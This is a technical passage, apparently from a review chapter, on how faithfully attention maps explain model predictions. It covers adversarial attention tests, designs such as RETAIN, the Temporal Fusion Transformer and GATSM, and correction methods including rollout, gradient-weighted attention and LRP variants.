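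They then measured how much attention varies when nobody is trying to change it, by training eight models from different random starting points and comparing the maps. For single sentences from film reviews, the maps were surprisingly stable. For patients without diabetes, they differed a lot from one training run to the next, so the adversarial weights that Jain and Wallace found for these patients look less remarkable. This variation is also a problem for defenders of attention, because a hospital that retrained its model might get a different heat map for the same patient, although each map could still accurately describe the model it came from.

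The third test was the complete adversarial model. Wiegreffe and Pinter trained it to minimise

$$\text{TVD}(\hat y_a,\hat y_b)-\lambda\,\text{KL}(\alpha_a\,\|\,\alpha_b)$$

The first term is the difference between the predictions of the adversary $a$ and the original model $b$, and the second is the difference between their attention weights. A larger $\lambda$ makes the adversary's attention differ more from the original's. Like Jain and Wallace, they reported the distance between attention maps as a Jensen-Shannon divergence, which cannot exceed 0.69. On film reviews, an adversary with an average divergence of 0.615 had an F1 of 0.905, compared with 0.902 for the original. On diabetes, a divergence of 0.409 did not lower F1, but a divergence of 0.646 lowered it to 0.690.

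Wiegreffe and Pinter concede that these results support the claim that attention is easy to manipulate, but they add that the separate search for each text considerably exaggerated how easy it is. In their example, that search moved all the attention to one arbitrary word, while the trained adversary still spread its attention over several words. The film review result is arguably worse for attention than they suggest, since the two models are equally accurate and their maps are nearly as different as possible. But the adversary has different parameters, and it may actually rely on different words.

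The last test imposed the attention weights that one model had computed for each text on a much simpler model, which processes every word separately. If the weights pick out useful words, the simple model should do well. The table gives its F1 scores.

| Weights imposed on the simple model | Diabetes | Anaemia | Film reviews | Film review sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.863 | 0.812 |
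| None (it learns its own) | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.888 | 0.817 |
| From the original LSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.905 | 0.824 |
| From the adversary | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.700 | 0.592 |

The original weights helped on all four tasks, even compared with weights the simple model had learned for itself. On both film review tasks, the adversary's weights were worse than equal weights. This is good evidence that ordinary training does not produce arbitrary attention. On anaemia, however, the adversary's weights worked as well as the original weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter attribute this to skewed data and a few telltale words, which kept the adversary's attention closer to the original. That may be right, but the divergences were not very different, at 0.58 on anaemia and 0.615 on film reviews. The diabetes result also needs some caution, because the adversary had itself become less accurate at this setting.

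A more basic limit is that this test shows the weights point to words that carry information about the correct answer, but not that the original LSTM relied on those words. Wiegreffe and Pinter describe the result as a measure of token importance that does not depend on the model, whereas faithfulness is about one particular model.

Wiegreffe and Pinter find Jain and Wallace's low correlations between attention and gradients convincing. They also conclude that the adversarial results should give pause to anyone who expects attention to provide the one true explanation of a prediction.

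### Tasks that need attention

*Attention Interpretability Across NLP Tasks* (Vashishth, Upadhyay and colleagues, 2019) reports results of the equal-weights test on a wider range of tasks. In single-text classification, equal weights lowered accuracy by about 0.5 percentage points on average. On the SNLI dataset, where the model had to judge whether one sentence followed from another, accuracy fell from 75.7% to 33.9%. In English-to-German translation of image captions, the BLEU score, which measures overlap with human translations, fell from 31.3 to 20.9.

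Vashishth and colleagues explain the contrast between tasks with one text and tasks with two by what the attention weights depend on. With a single text, the score for a word depends only on that word's vector and on learned constants. They argue that the layer then works as a gate that raises or lowers each word's contribution, and that its weights do not reflect the model's reasoning. With two texts, the weight on a word in one text also depends on the other text.

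The argument about gates is not very persuasive. If a gate shut out every word except "terrible", a reader would learn a good deal about why a model classified a film review as negative. The evidence from sentence pairs is also weaker than it looks. With equal weights, accuracy fell to 33.9 per cent, about what one would get by guessing among the three possible answers. This is unsurprising, because in the main model's equations the final classifier receives only a weighted average of the first sentence's vectors, and the second sentence can affect the answer only by changing the weights. Equal weights therefore prevent the model from using the second sentence at all. Translation is a fairer comparison, because the model with equal weights still receives an average of the whole source sentence.

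Vashishth and colleagues also showed annotators the three most attended words for 200 examples per task, half of them with shuffled weights. For both film reviews and questions about short stories, the annotators usually found these words relevant with the original weights, but found most of them irrelevant with shuffled weights. With shuffled weights, the film review model still got 84 per cent of its answers right, while the short story model got only 24 per cent right. The annotators' judgements, which measure plausibility, were similar for the two tasks, so only the change in predictions distinguished them.

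Shuffling the attention weights of BERT, a Transformer, lowered its accuracy even on single texts. The gate argument does not apply to self-attention, because each weight depends on two positions. But some Transformers, such as Liang and colleagues' forecasters, don't need their attention weights. Developers can check whether a model needs them fairly easily by retraining it with equal attention weights.

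### Keeping each vector close to its own input

Even when a model needs attention, the blending of neighbouring inputs before the attention layer remains a problem. Developers can try to limit this blending during training.

Mohankumar, Nema and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Transparent and Explainable Attention Models*, measured how similar the vectors inside an LSTM are. Their measure, conicity, is the average cosine between each vector and the mean of all the vectors in the text:

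$$\text{conicity}(h_1,\dots,h_m)=\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^m\cos\Big(h_i,\ \frac1m\sum_{j=1}^m h_j\Big)$$

A similarity of 1 means that all the vectors point the same way. In ordinary LSTMs, it ranged from 0.43 to 0.77, depending on the dataset, compared with 0.02 to 0.30 for vectors with random directions. This similarity helps explain why shuffling the attention weights often has little effect.

They tried two remedies. One subtracts from each new vector its component along the mean of the earlier vectors. The other, the Diversity LSTM, adds a conicity penalty to the training objective. On film reviews, the penalty reduced conicity from 0.69 to 0.08 and accuracy from 89.5 to 88.5 per cent. Accuracy fell further on questions about CNN articles, from 63.1 to 58.2 per cent.

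Shuffling the attention weights changed the output of the new models much more than that of the ordinary LSTM. On several datasets, the new models also changed their decisions after far fewer of the most attended vectors were removed. In Yelp reviews, where punctuation makes up 11 per cent of the tokens, the ordinary LSTM gave it 28.6 per cent of its attention and the Diversity LSTM gave it 3.1 per cent. Annotators preferred the new models' heat maps in 62 to 99 per cent of cases, depending on the dataset.

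Agreement with gradients also improved. The correlation rose from 0.43 to 0.77 on Amazon reviews, for example, though it fell from 0.58 to 0.51 on SNLI. Mohankumar and colleagues used Pearson correlations instead of Kendall's τ because the largest scores dominate them, so unimportant words add less noise. By this measure, even the ordinary LSTM reached 0.80 on film reviews and 0.72 on newsgroup posts. Jain and Wallace had found almost no agreement on the newsgroup task for posts about baseball. Jain and Wallace's LSTM read the text in both directions, so the results are not strictly comparable, but the gap suggests that noise caused some of the low correlations.

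Diverse vectors are not necessarily faithful to their own inputs. An LSTM could satisfy the penalty while storing information about "waste" in the vector for the next word. Tutek and Šnajder (2020), in *Staying True to Your Word*, address this more directly. Their "tying" penalty is proportional to the average squared distance between each LSTM vector $h_t$ and the embedding $e_t$, the vector that represented the word before the LSTM read the text:

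$$\frac{\delta}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\lVert h_t-e_t\rVert^2$$

They also tried a second training task, filling in masked words, and a simpler method that appends each word's embedding to its LSTM vector. On film reviews, shuffling the attention weights lowered F1 by 13.4 points in the ordinary model and 43.3 points in the tied model. Tying itself lowered F1 by 1.2 points. With the appended embedding, shuffling lowered F1 by 14.0 points, almost the same as in the ordinary model, presumably because the model could still make predictions without using the embedding.

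A short calculation shows why the ordinary model cared so little about its weights. The output score is a linear function of the attention-weighted average, and the weights sum to 1, so

$$W\sum_i\alpha_i h_i+b=\sum_i\alpha_i\,(Wh_i+b)$$

The bracket on the right is the score the model would give if all its attention were on word $i$. The prediction is a weighted average of these single-word scores. In an example from Tutek and Šnajder, most words in the ordinary model, including neutral ones, had nearly the same score as the whole sentence. The LSTM had already spread the information behind the prediction across the sentence, so it hardly mattered which words received the attention. With tying, neutral words had scores close to undecided, and only a few words had strong ones.

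Tutek and Šnajder say that their fix is not sufficient and that a single bad explanation could still do harm. The benefit was also inconsistent in deeper models. With three LSTM layers, shuffling lowered the tied film review model's score by 21.3 points instead of 43.3, while the drop for the masked-word method rose from 26.5 to 84.5. A large drop shows only that the output depends on the weights, which is necessary for a faithful map but doesn't guarantee one. These remedies must also be applied during training, so they can't help someone explain a sepsis predictor that is already in use.

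### RETAIN and the contribution formula

One way to keep the vectors separate is to avoid running a recurrent network over them. *RETAIN* (Choi, Bahadori and colleagues, 2016) did this three years before the dispute began. Its model predicts heart failure from a patient's past visits, each a list of codes for diagnoses, medications and procedures. Recurrent networks compute the attention weights, but the vectors they multiply are computed directly from the codes.

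The model first adds up the vectors of all the codes recorded at a visit. If $x_{jk}$ is 1 when visit $j$ includes code $k$ and 0 otherwise, and $e_k$ is the learned vector for code $k$, the visit's vector is $v_j=\sum_k x_{jk}e_k$. Two recurrent networks then read the visits from the latest to the earliest. One produces an ordinary attention weight $\alpha_j$ for each visit. The other produces a list of numbers $\beta_j$ between −1 and 1, one for each entry of the visit's vector, which can shrink an entry or reverse its sign. The model multiplies everything together, adds up the visits and applies a linear layer with weights $w$ and constant $b$:

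$$s=w^\top\sum_j\alpha_j\,(\beta_j\odot v_j)+b$$

Here $\odot$ means multiplying entry by entry. A standard function turns the score $s$ into a probability. Because every step after the weights is linear, one can substitute the definition of $v_j$ and take the sums outside:

$$s=b+\sum_j\sum_k\underbrace{\alpha_j\;w^\top(\beta_j\odot e_k)\;x_{jk}}_{\text{contribution of code }k\text{ at visit }j}$$

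A code's contribution is its visit's attention weight multiplied by the code's effect on the score. Suppose a visit has a weight of 0.5 and includes codes for a heart valve disease, with an effect of 1.2, and a skin disorder, with an effect of 0.02. The contributions are 0.6 and 0.01. Both codes have the same attention weight, so the weight alone would not show which contributed more. Like the products of weight and value in the electricity example, contributions can be negative, and together with $b$ they sum exactly to the score.

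This transparency barely reduced accuracy. Choi and colleagues trained RETAIN on the records of 3,884 heart failure patients and 28,903 controls from Sutter Health, an American health system. Its AUC, the probability that it ranks a random heart failure patient above a random control, was 0.8705, compared with 0.8706 for a standard recurrent network and 0.7900 for logistic regression on counts of the codes.

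RETAIN's contributions show exactly how the final sum was reached, but they are a less reliable guide to what would happen if the record were different, because the formula holds the attention weights fixed. Both $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on all the visits, so removing a code would change the contributions of the others. In one of the paper's examples, adding two heart medications to a patient's record lowered the predicted risk from 0.247 to 0.217. The medications had negative contributions, but they also reduced the positive contributions of heart valve disease and an irregular heartbeat at the last visit. A doctor who read only the medications' own contributions would miss that part of their effect.

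### The Temporal Fusion Transformer

*Temporal Fusion Transformers for Interpretable Multi-horizon Time Series Forecasting* (Lim, Arık and colleagues, 2019) introduced a model that combines an LSTM with one attention layer. It forecasts several future time steps at once and gives a range for each. It accepts past measurements, fixed facts such as a shop's location, and things known in advance such as holidays. It produces two sets of weights meant for people to read, one over variables and one over time.

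The weights over variables come first. The model turns each variable at time $t$ into a vector. A small network reads all of these vectors, together with a summary of the fixed facts, and a softmax turns its output into one weight $v_t^{(j)}$ per variable. After processing each variable's vector separately to obtain $\tilde\xi_t^{(j)}$, the model combines them into a single vector for that time step:

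$$\tilde\xi_t=\sum_j v_t^{(j)}\,\tilde\xi_t^{(j)}$$

These selection weights add a variable axis, which ordinary attention maps lack, so lactate and heart rate would each get a share of the weight at hour 31.

An LSTM then reads the combined vectors in order, so each time step can reflect local patterns such as a sudden rise. Another step adds information about the fixed facts before the vectors reach the attention layer.

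In a standard Transformer each head has its own value matrix, so averaging the heads' maps can be misleading. Suppose one head gives an hour a weight of 0.7 and a value of 5, and a second head gives it a weight of 0.1 and a value of −35. If the layer averages the heads, their contributions of 3.5 and −3.5 cancel out, but the average map still shows a weight of 0.4. Lim and colleagues make all the heads share one value matrix $W_V$ and average their outputs. For $m$ heads with maps $A_1,\dots,A_m$, the result is

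$$\tilde H=\frac1m\sum_{h=1}^m A_h\,(VW_V)=\Big(\frac1m\sum_{h=1}^m A_h\Big)VW_V$$

If two heads give weights of 0.7 and 0.1 to a shared value of 5, they contribute 3.5 and 0.5. The average contribution is 2.0, which equals the average weight of 0.4 times 5. The averaged map therefore shows the weights that the layer applied. Lim and colleagues also use a single attention layer, so there is only one map to read.

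After the attention layer, the model passes each vector through another small network and computes the forecasts. Learned gates along the way let it reduce the influence of parts it doesn't need. One gated connection skips the attention block and carries the LSTM's output directly to the end.

To assess importance over time, Lim and colleagues fixed the forecast horizon and collected the attention weight on each past position across the whole test set. For hourly electricity use and road traffic, the average weights peaked clearly at daily intervals. For stock index volatility, they were about equal across past positions. Lim and colleagues also measured how far the attention at each moment departed from its average pattern, and found large differences around the 2008 financial crisis.

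The selection weights gave equally sensible results. Among the past inputs for electricity, the hour of the day had a median weight of 0.462 and past electricity use 0.359. For grocery sales, past sales had the highest weight, 0.324. But each weight is a share within one category of input, so the customer's identifier got a weight of 1.000 in the electricity model because it was the only fixed input. Lim and colleagues note that the important variables make intuitive sense, which supports the plausibility of the explanation but not its faithfulness.

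The model's accuracy seems to depend on its attention. Lim and colleagues replaced the attention map with a table of trained constants, which could not adapt to the input. This is a stricter test than using equal weights, because the constants can still capture a daily cycle. Removing either the adaptive attention or the LSTM increased the error of the upper forecasts by more than 6 per cent on average and by more than 20 per cent on some datasets.

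### What the Temporal Fusion Transformer's design guarantees

The averaged map correctly describes how the attention layer mixed the vectors it received, but not what those vectors contained. The LSTM has already carried information forward from earlier hours, so a high weight on yesterday at noon may reflect something that happened yesterday morning. The model adds each time step's own vector back to the LSTM's output, but this resembles the methods that Tutek and Šnajder found to have little effect in text models. The training objective does not require the LSTM's vectors to stay close to their inputs.

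The skip connection around the attention block creates a second gap. If the LSTM's output already contains most of the information needed for the forecast, that information can bypass the attention block, and the map will not show it.

The selection weights have a similar weakness. If a variable has a weight of zero at some hour, its vector does not enter the combined vector for that hour. But the network that sets the weights takes every variable as input. A variable with almost no weight could still affect how much weight the others get, so an auditor could not safely conclude from a low weight that the model does not use it.

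A study of elephant seals shows how these gaps complicate interpretation. Medina Hernández, Rodríguez and colleagues (2025), in *Improving prediction region accuracy in marine animal movement with temporal fusion transformer*, trained the model on the tracks of 434 seals. When it forecast where a seal would go, past coordinates had the highest selection weights, as one would expect. But the oldest day of the input received about half of the attention. It would be odd if a seal's oldest known position mattered most, because most of the older models struggled to beat a forecast that simply repeated its last known position. One possible explanation is that the LSTM and the path around the attention block already supply the recent positions, leaving the attention layer to retrieve older ones. Medina Hernández and colleagues did not test this. They did use SHAP, but on a separate model that predicted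 the size of the forecaster's errors, so it could not show which positions the forecasts depended on.

### GATSM, a model without the LSTM

Kim, Lee and Kim (2026), in *Transparent Networks for Multivariate Time Series*, avoid mixing time steps before the attention layer. Their model, GATSM, passes each measurement through a function that depends only on that variable and its value. The functions are the same at every time step, and the model builds all of them from 100 shared building blocks. Attention then weighs the results over time. If $f_m$ is the function for variable $m$, $a_{k,t,u}$ is the weight that head $k$ gives to time $u$ when predicting at time $t$, and $w_{k,m}$ is a learned output weight, the prediction is

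$$\hat y_t=\sum_{u\le t}\ \sum_m\ \sum_k a_{k,t,u}\,f_m(x_{u,m})\,w_{k,m}$$

GATSM's output, like RETAIN's, is an exact sum with one term for every variable at every time step. The attention weights depend on all the variables, so changing one input can alter the contributions of others, as it can in RETAIN. The paper's plots of important time steps may mislead, because they add up attention over the heads without the output weights, which differ from head to head. The full contributions do not have this problem.

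Such a model can reveal behaviour that looks wrong, and a developer could act on that information. When Kim and colleagues trained GATSM to predict particulate pollution, its function for sulphur dioxide fell at high concentrations, although the two pollutants usually rise together. They suspect that there were too few high readings to learn from, or that other variables interfered.

Across eight datasets and 16 models, GATSM had the best average rank, 3.375, ahead of a standard Transformer at 4.125. The Transformer was clearly better on some datasets with strong temporal patterns, such as air quality, where it explained 71 per cent of the variance and GATSM explained 58 per cent. Kim and colleagues attribute this to interactions between variables, which a sum of separate functions cannot capture well.

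GATSM's results on sepsis are a warning for anyone who wants to read attention maps in hospitals. On the sepsis data, the model had an AUC of 0.797 with its attention layer and 0.798 without attention or any information about time. On the air quality data, the same change lowered the explained variance from 58 to 30 per cent. GATSM's sepsis predictions evidently gain nothing from using the earlier hours, so there would be little for a heat map of those hours to show, however transparent the rest of the model is.

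## The case for correcting attention before reading it

RETAIN and GATSM make attention easier to trace by design. Other researchers leave a trained model unchanged and correct its attention map. They accept that a raw map can mislead, but argue that the model contains the information needed to correct it.

As the electricity example showed, a raw attention map leaves out the value vectors and cannot show that an input counted against the prediction. It also omits the mixing in earlier layers and the residual and feed-forward paths. Some of its brightest cells may come from attention sinks, which *An equality condition for the Dobrushin bound on attention rollout* (Rola, 2026) defines as tokens that receive disproportionate attention from many others. A sink can receive this attention despite carrying almost no content. Each correction fixes some of these omissions, and the corrections that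 fix the most tend to rely least on the attention weights.

### The length of each contribution

Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, start with the value vectors. A head's output at position $i$ is the weighted sum

$$y_i=\sum_j\alpha_{ij}f(x_j),\qquad f(x)=(xW^V+b^V)W^O$$

where $\alpha_{ij}$ is the attention weight on position $j$ and $f(x_j)$ is that position's value vector after multiplication by the layer's output matrix $W^O$. Their norm-based analysis scores each position by the length of its whole term, $\lVert\alpha_{ij}f(x_j)\rVert$, instead of the weight alone. The length of a single number is its absolute value, so the three measurements in the electricity example score 0, 1.0 and 0.1, where their attention weights were 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. The second measurement, which supplied nearly all of the output, now comes first.

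Kobayashi and colleagues then checked whether large weights and short vectors go together in a trained model by running BERT on 992 pairs of paragraphs from Wikipedia. Earlier researchers had noticed that BERT gives very large weights to the separator token, a marker between passages, even though changing those weights barely affects its predictions. Kobayashi and colleagues found that the separator contributes little because its vectors tend to be short where its weights are large (rank correlation −0.69). The pattern was weaker for commas and full stops (−0.25) and almost absent for ordinary words (−0.06). Softmax weights have to sum to 1, so a head with no information to collect must still put its attention somewhere. These results support the idea that it puts it on the separator.

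The correction matters most for special tokens, and it is less clear how much it would change a map of hourly readings, which contain no punctuation. It would help if the model used an uninformative hour as an attention sink. The lengths of BERT's vectors typically varied by about 22 per cent around the average for their head, which would leave many rankings unchanged.

In a German-to-English translation model, norms also matched words across the two languages better than weights did. In the best layer, the error rate against human alignments was 25.0 per cent with norms, down from 29.8 per cent with weights. This is encouraging, but agreement with human alignments is closer to a measure of plausibility than of faithfulness.

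Lengths have no sign, so the third measurement's contribution of −0.1 appears as 0.1. They also cannot show how a contribution affects the rest of the network. Two long vectors may cancel each other out, or a long vector may point in a direction that has no effect on the later layers.

### Tracing attention through several layers

Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, address the mixing across layers. Their method, attention rollout, first averages the heads' maps in each layer to get one map $A^{(\ell)}$. It then averages that map with the identity matrix $I$, which represents the residual connection, and multiplies the results for all $L$ layers:

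$$R=\tfrac12\big(I+A^{(L)}\big)\cdots\tfrac12\big(I+A^{(1)}\big)$$

Take a model with two positions and two layers. The rows of the first layer's map are (0.2, 0.8) and (0.6, 0.4), and those of the second layer's map are (0.9, 0.1) and (0.3, 0.7). Averaging each map with the identity and multiplying gives

$$\begin{pmatrix}0.95&0.05\\0.15&0.85\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}0.6&0.4\\0.3&0.7\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}0.585&0.415\\0.345&0.655\end{pmatrix}$$

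In the last layer's map, position 1 takes 0.9 from itself and 0.1 from position 2. Rollout attributes 0.585 of position 1 to the first input and 0.415 to the second, because position 1 had already absorbed much of the second input in the first layer. Each rollout entry is a sum over paths, as *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer* (2022) explains. The 0.585 is the sum of 0.57 from the path that stays at position 1 and 0.015 from the path that goes through position 2 and back.

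Abnar and Zuidema tested rollout on a six-layer Transformer that predicts whether the next verb in a sentence is singular or plural. They compared the classification token's attention to each word with the effect of blanking out that word. In the final layer, the average rank correlation was 0.29 for raw attention and 0.71 for rollout. A variant called attention flow, which treats attention weights as pipe capacities, did about as well as rollout. The gain nearly disappeared on a sentiment model based on DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, where the correlation with input gradients was 0.09 for raw attention and 0.13 for rollout.

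Rollout assumes that the residual connection and the attention layer each supply half of the result. In the example, the ranking of the two inputs for position 1 reverses once attention supplies more than about 61 per cent. Without the residual connection, position 1 would depend on the inputs by 0.24 and 0.76. Real models need not split the result evenly, and Rola notes that DINOv2, an image model, learns its own multipliers for each branch. Rola also gives a case in which the assumption destroys information. If two positions attend only to each other, averaging the attention matrix with the identity matrix turns both rows into (0.5, 0.5), so rollout can no longer distinguish the positions.

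Multiplying many such maps makes this blurring worse. Biccari, Huang and Zuazua (2026), in *Interior interpretability with attention rollout*, trained Transformers with 3 to 20 layers to predict people's ages from 72 variables, most of them blood measurements. They measured how much the rows of the rollout matrix differed using the Dobrushin coefficient, which is half the largest total difference between any two rows. It ranges from 0, when all rows are identical, to 1, and is 0.24 in the two-position example. In their models it fell from 0.17 with 3 layers to 0.00076 with 11 layers and 0.0000015 with 20, while accuracy stayed about the same. In a deep model, the rollout matrix therefore shows every position as nearly the same mixture of inputs.

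The shared mixture could still be informative, since it was clearly less even in the trained models than in untrained ones. But Biccari and colleagues warn that identical rows alone are not evidence of learning. They also do not treat rollout as a faithful attribution, because it omits values, normalisation and feed-forward layers.

Rollout needs a further adjustment for forecasting models that hide later time steps from earlier ones. In these models, more of the sequence can see early positions, and Abnar and Zuidema point out that this biases rollout towards those positions unless it is corrected. *Transformers for dynamical systems learn transfer operators in-context* (2026) applies rollout to a two-layer model of this kind and averages over many test sequences to summarise how the model distributes influence across time lags. This average describes the model's general behaviour and cannot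 explain an individual forecast.

### Weighting attention by its effect on the output

Neither norms nor rollout take account of what the model is predicting. A sepsis predictor's rollout map would be the same whether one asked why the risk was high or why it wasn't higher. Gradient-weighted attention multiplies each weight by the gradient of a chosen output with respect to that weight. Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2021), in *Generic Attention-model Explainability for Interpreting Bi-Modal and Encoder-Decoder Transformers*, combine it with a layer-by-layer update:

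$$\bar A=\mathbb{E}_h\big[(\nabla A\odot A)^+\big],\qquad R\leftarrow R+\bar A R$$

$\nabla A$ holds the gradients, $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry, the plus sign replaces negative products with zero, and $\mathbb{E}_h$ averages over the heads. $R$ starts as the identity matrix, and each layer updates it in turn. Apart from the halving, this is rollout with $\bar A$ in place of the plain attention map. In a classifier, one then reads the row of $R$ for the token that feeds the final prediction.

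Eggen and colleagues explain why multiplying by the gradient makes sense. If $g$ is the output as a function of one head's attention map, a first-order approximation is

$$g(A)\approx\sum_{i,j}A_{ij}\,\frac{\partial g}{\partial A_{ij}}$$

Each product therefore estimates how much one attention weight contributed. In the electricity example, if the head's output is the forecast, the gradient with respect to each weight is the value that weight multiplies. The products are then 0, 1.0 and −0.1, which are the exact signed contributions. Chefer and colleagues' rule drops the −0.1. To explain why the forecast wasn't higher, one would take the gradient of the negative forecast, and the map would show only the third measurement.

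The baseline for this approximation is a map of zeros, which no softmax can produce, and this can distort the products. Suppose that all three values were 10 higher, at 10, 15 and 9. Since the weights sum to 1, the output would rise by exactly 10 whatever the weights were, so where the model attends would matter just as much as before. But the products would be 7.0, 3.0 and 0.9, in the same order as the raw weights. Norm-based scores have the same weakness.

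Grad-SAM, which Barkan, Hauon and colleagues (2021), in *Grad-SAM*, introduced for BERT, is simpler. It does not multiply the layers together. For a text of $N$ tokens and a model with $L$ layers of $M$ heads, the score of token $i$ is the average

$$r_i=\frac{1}{LMN}\sum_{l,m,j}A^{lm}_{ij}\,\max\!\big(0,\,G^{lm}_{ij}\big)$$

where $G^{lm}_{ij}$ is the gradient for that weight. They drop negative gradients for a practical reason. Across BERT's 144 heads, Barkan and colleagues found a large number of near-zero attention weights with negative gradients, whose sum could drown out the few large positive products.

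That may be a good reason to drop them from an average, but it limits what the explanation can show. A doctor reading such a map would see which measurements raised the estimated risk of sepsis, but not the normal lactate that lowered it.

### Passing relevance back from the output

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) goes further by tracing the prediction back through the whole network. It treats the output score as the total relevance and divides it among the inputs of the last layer, then among the inputs of the layer before, and so on. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) describes the underlying principle of conservation, which is that the relevance in every layer sums to the prediction score.

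Where the network adds two numbers, LRP usually divides relevance in proportion to them. If the residual connection carries 3 and the attention layer adds 1, a relevance of 0.8 splits into 0.6 and 0.2. If the attention layer adds −2.9, the sum is only 0.1 and the shares become 24 and −23.2. These still sum to 0.8 but are too large to be useful, so implementations limit them by adding a small constant to the denominator, which is the sum of the two numbers.

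Chefer and colleagues' earlier method, from *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* (2020), computes LRP scores for the attention weights, multiplies those scores by the gradients, and combines the layers as above. Their 2021 method uses the raw attention weights instead of the LRP scores, which makes it much easier to apply to other kinds of attention.

Extending LRP to every part of a Transformer proved harder, because attention multiplies quantities that both depend on the input, and normalisation divides by quantities that also depend on it. *XAI for Transformers* (2022) shows that conservation can break down badly as a result, and proposes treating the attention weights and normalisation factors as constants. This restores conservation, but Edin, Christensen and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation*,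 object that it discards potentially crucial information about why the model attended where it did.

AttnLRP, which Achtibat and colleagues published in 2024, keeps that information. Where the model multiplies two quantities, AttnLRP gives each half of the relevance. In the electricity example, the second measurement's contribution of 1.0 is the product of the weight 0.2 and the value 5. The weight and the value each receive 0.5, and the weight's share continues back through the softmax to the queries and keys. Without the halving, an input that affects both factors would count twice. Edin and colleagues illustrate this with an input of 3 and query and key matrices that are just the numbers 4 and 5. The query is 12, the key is 15 and their product is 180, but multiplying the input by the gradient gives 360.

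AttnLRP needs only one backward pass. *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) expresses a closely related method as the input multiplied by a modified gradient, and applies it to trained forecasting models.

Bakish, Zimerman and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting LRP*, argue that all these methods lose track of the position vectors that many Transformers add to their inputs. Bakish and colleagues divide the relevance of each sum between position and content with the proportional rule for additions. Suppose that one entry of the sum has relevance $r$ and consists of $p$ from the position and $e$ from the content. Leaving aside the small constant in the denominator, the position then receives

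$$r\cdot\frac{p}{p+e}$$

If one entry of an hour's vector is the sum of 1 from the reading and 3 from the position, three quarters of its relevance belongs to the position. A method that reports only the reading's share leaves out the rest, so its scores no longer sum to the output. For models that encode position by rotating the queries and keys, a different rule is applied in every layer to obtain that layer's positional relevance.

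Bakish and colleagues report that their method clearly outperforms AttnLRP on both language and image tasks, and that in some cases positional relevance alone beats standard methods. This could matter a lot for time series, where a forecast may depend on an hour being the most recent one, regardless of its reading. However, their final score adds the two kinds of relevance together, so a user could not tell which kind made an hour bright. The score also keeps only positive entries, so it no longer satisfies the conservation property that motivated the method.

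### Highlighted inputs that count against the prediction

Liu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test*, asked whether explanations get the direction of an effect right. Their test takes the input $x^*$ with the largest score in absolute terms, $w(x^*)$, removes it, and measures the change in the model's confidence in its original prediction:

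$$\Delta C=f(x)_{\hat y}-f(x\setminus x^*)_{\hat y},\qquad\text{violation if } w(x^*)\,\Delta C<0$$

A positive score should mean that removing the input lowers the model's confidence in its prediction. In one restaurant review, the model predicted a negative rating, and raw attention gave positive weights to both "horrible garbage" and "good service", even though "good service" counted against the prediction.

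The test used two Transformers that answer questions about images, VisualBERT and LXMERT. The table shows each method's average violation rate (lower is better) and its comprehensiveness from a deletion test (higher is better).

| Method | What it adds to raw attention | Violations | Comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | – | 46.8% | 0.028 |
| Raw attention | – | 45.4% | 0.136 |
| Attention × length of value | Size of contribution | 42.3% | 0.146 |
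| Attention rollout | Earlier layers, residual path | 43.4% | 0.073 |
| Integrated gradients | (does not use attention weights) | 41.9% | 0.120 |
| Gradient × LRP score (Chefer, 2020) | Effect on output, all layers | 26.5% | 0.194 |
| Gradient-weighted attention (Chefer, 2021) | Effect on output, all layers | 21.2% | 0.318 |

All the methods had some violations. Gradient-weighted attention had the fewest, and it also had the best comprehensiveness. Rollout, a correction that had looked promising on verbs, hardly beat random scores on violations and did worse than raw attention on comprehensiveness. In simpler models with one attention layer on top, multiplying attention by its gradient reduced violations from 30.9 to 6.9 per cent.

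The test is a little unfair to methods whose scores are always positive. Someone could take a bright cell to mean only that it mattered, not that it supported the prediction, and under that reading raw attention is not wrong when the cell counts against the prediction. Liu and colleagues would reply that people do read heat maps as reasons for the prediction, and they are probably right.

They attribute the success of gradients largely to their signs, but their own results don't quite support this. On Yelp reviews, raw attention had a violation rate of 31 per cent. Multiplying it by only the sign of the gradient reduced this to 16 per cent, and multiplying it by only the size reduced it to 15 per cent. On news articles the size helped much more than the sign, with a rate of 7 per cent for the size and 18 per cent for the sign. One explanation is that the size picks out inputs that affect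 the prediction, and such inputs usually support it. An input that hardly matters will move the confidence up or down more or less at random. Only the full gradient reduced the rates to 2 and 3 per cent, so both parts seem necessary.

### How the softmax can hide an influence

Gradients can also miss an input's importance when several inputs carry the same information. Edin and colleagues give an example with attention weights of 0.5, 0.5 and 0 and values of 1, 1 and 0, for which the output is 1. Removing the first position makes the softmax move its weight to the second, which has the same value, so the output is still 1. The same happens when only the second is removed. They call this attention self-repair. Removing both positions moves the attention to the third, and the output drops to 0.

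It affects gradients because of how the softmax works. Let $a_j$ be the score of position $j$ before the softmax, $s_j$ its weight after it, and $g_j$ the gradient of the output $z$ with respect to $s_j$. Then

$$\frac{\partial z}{\partial a_j}=s_j\sum_{k\neq j}s_k\,(g_j-g_k)$$

In the example, the only two positions with any weight have the same $g$, so the difference is zero. The third position has a different $g$ but no weight. The gradient with respect to the first score is therefore zero, even though the gradient with respect to the first weight is 1. More generally, raising one score takes weight from the others, and if the others contribute the same thing, the gain and the loss cancel.

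Gradient-weighted attention largely avoids this problem because it stops at the attention weights. It would score the three positions 0.5, 0.5 and 0. A method that continues to the inputs still captures what each position contributed through its value, but it can miss how the position attracted attention.

However, gradients that stop at the weights miss competition between measurements, as the electricity example shows. The product for the first measurement is 0, although its presence lowers the output by drawing attention away from the other two. The gradients with respect to the scores are −0.63, 0.82 and −0.19, so they reflect this competition, but they miss redundancy.

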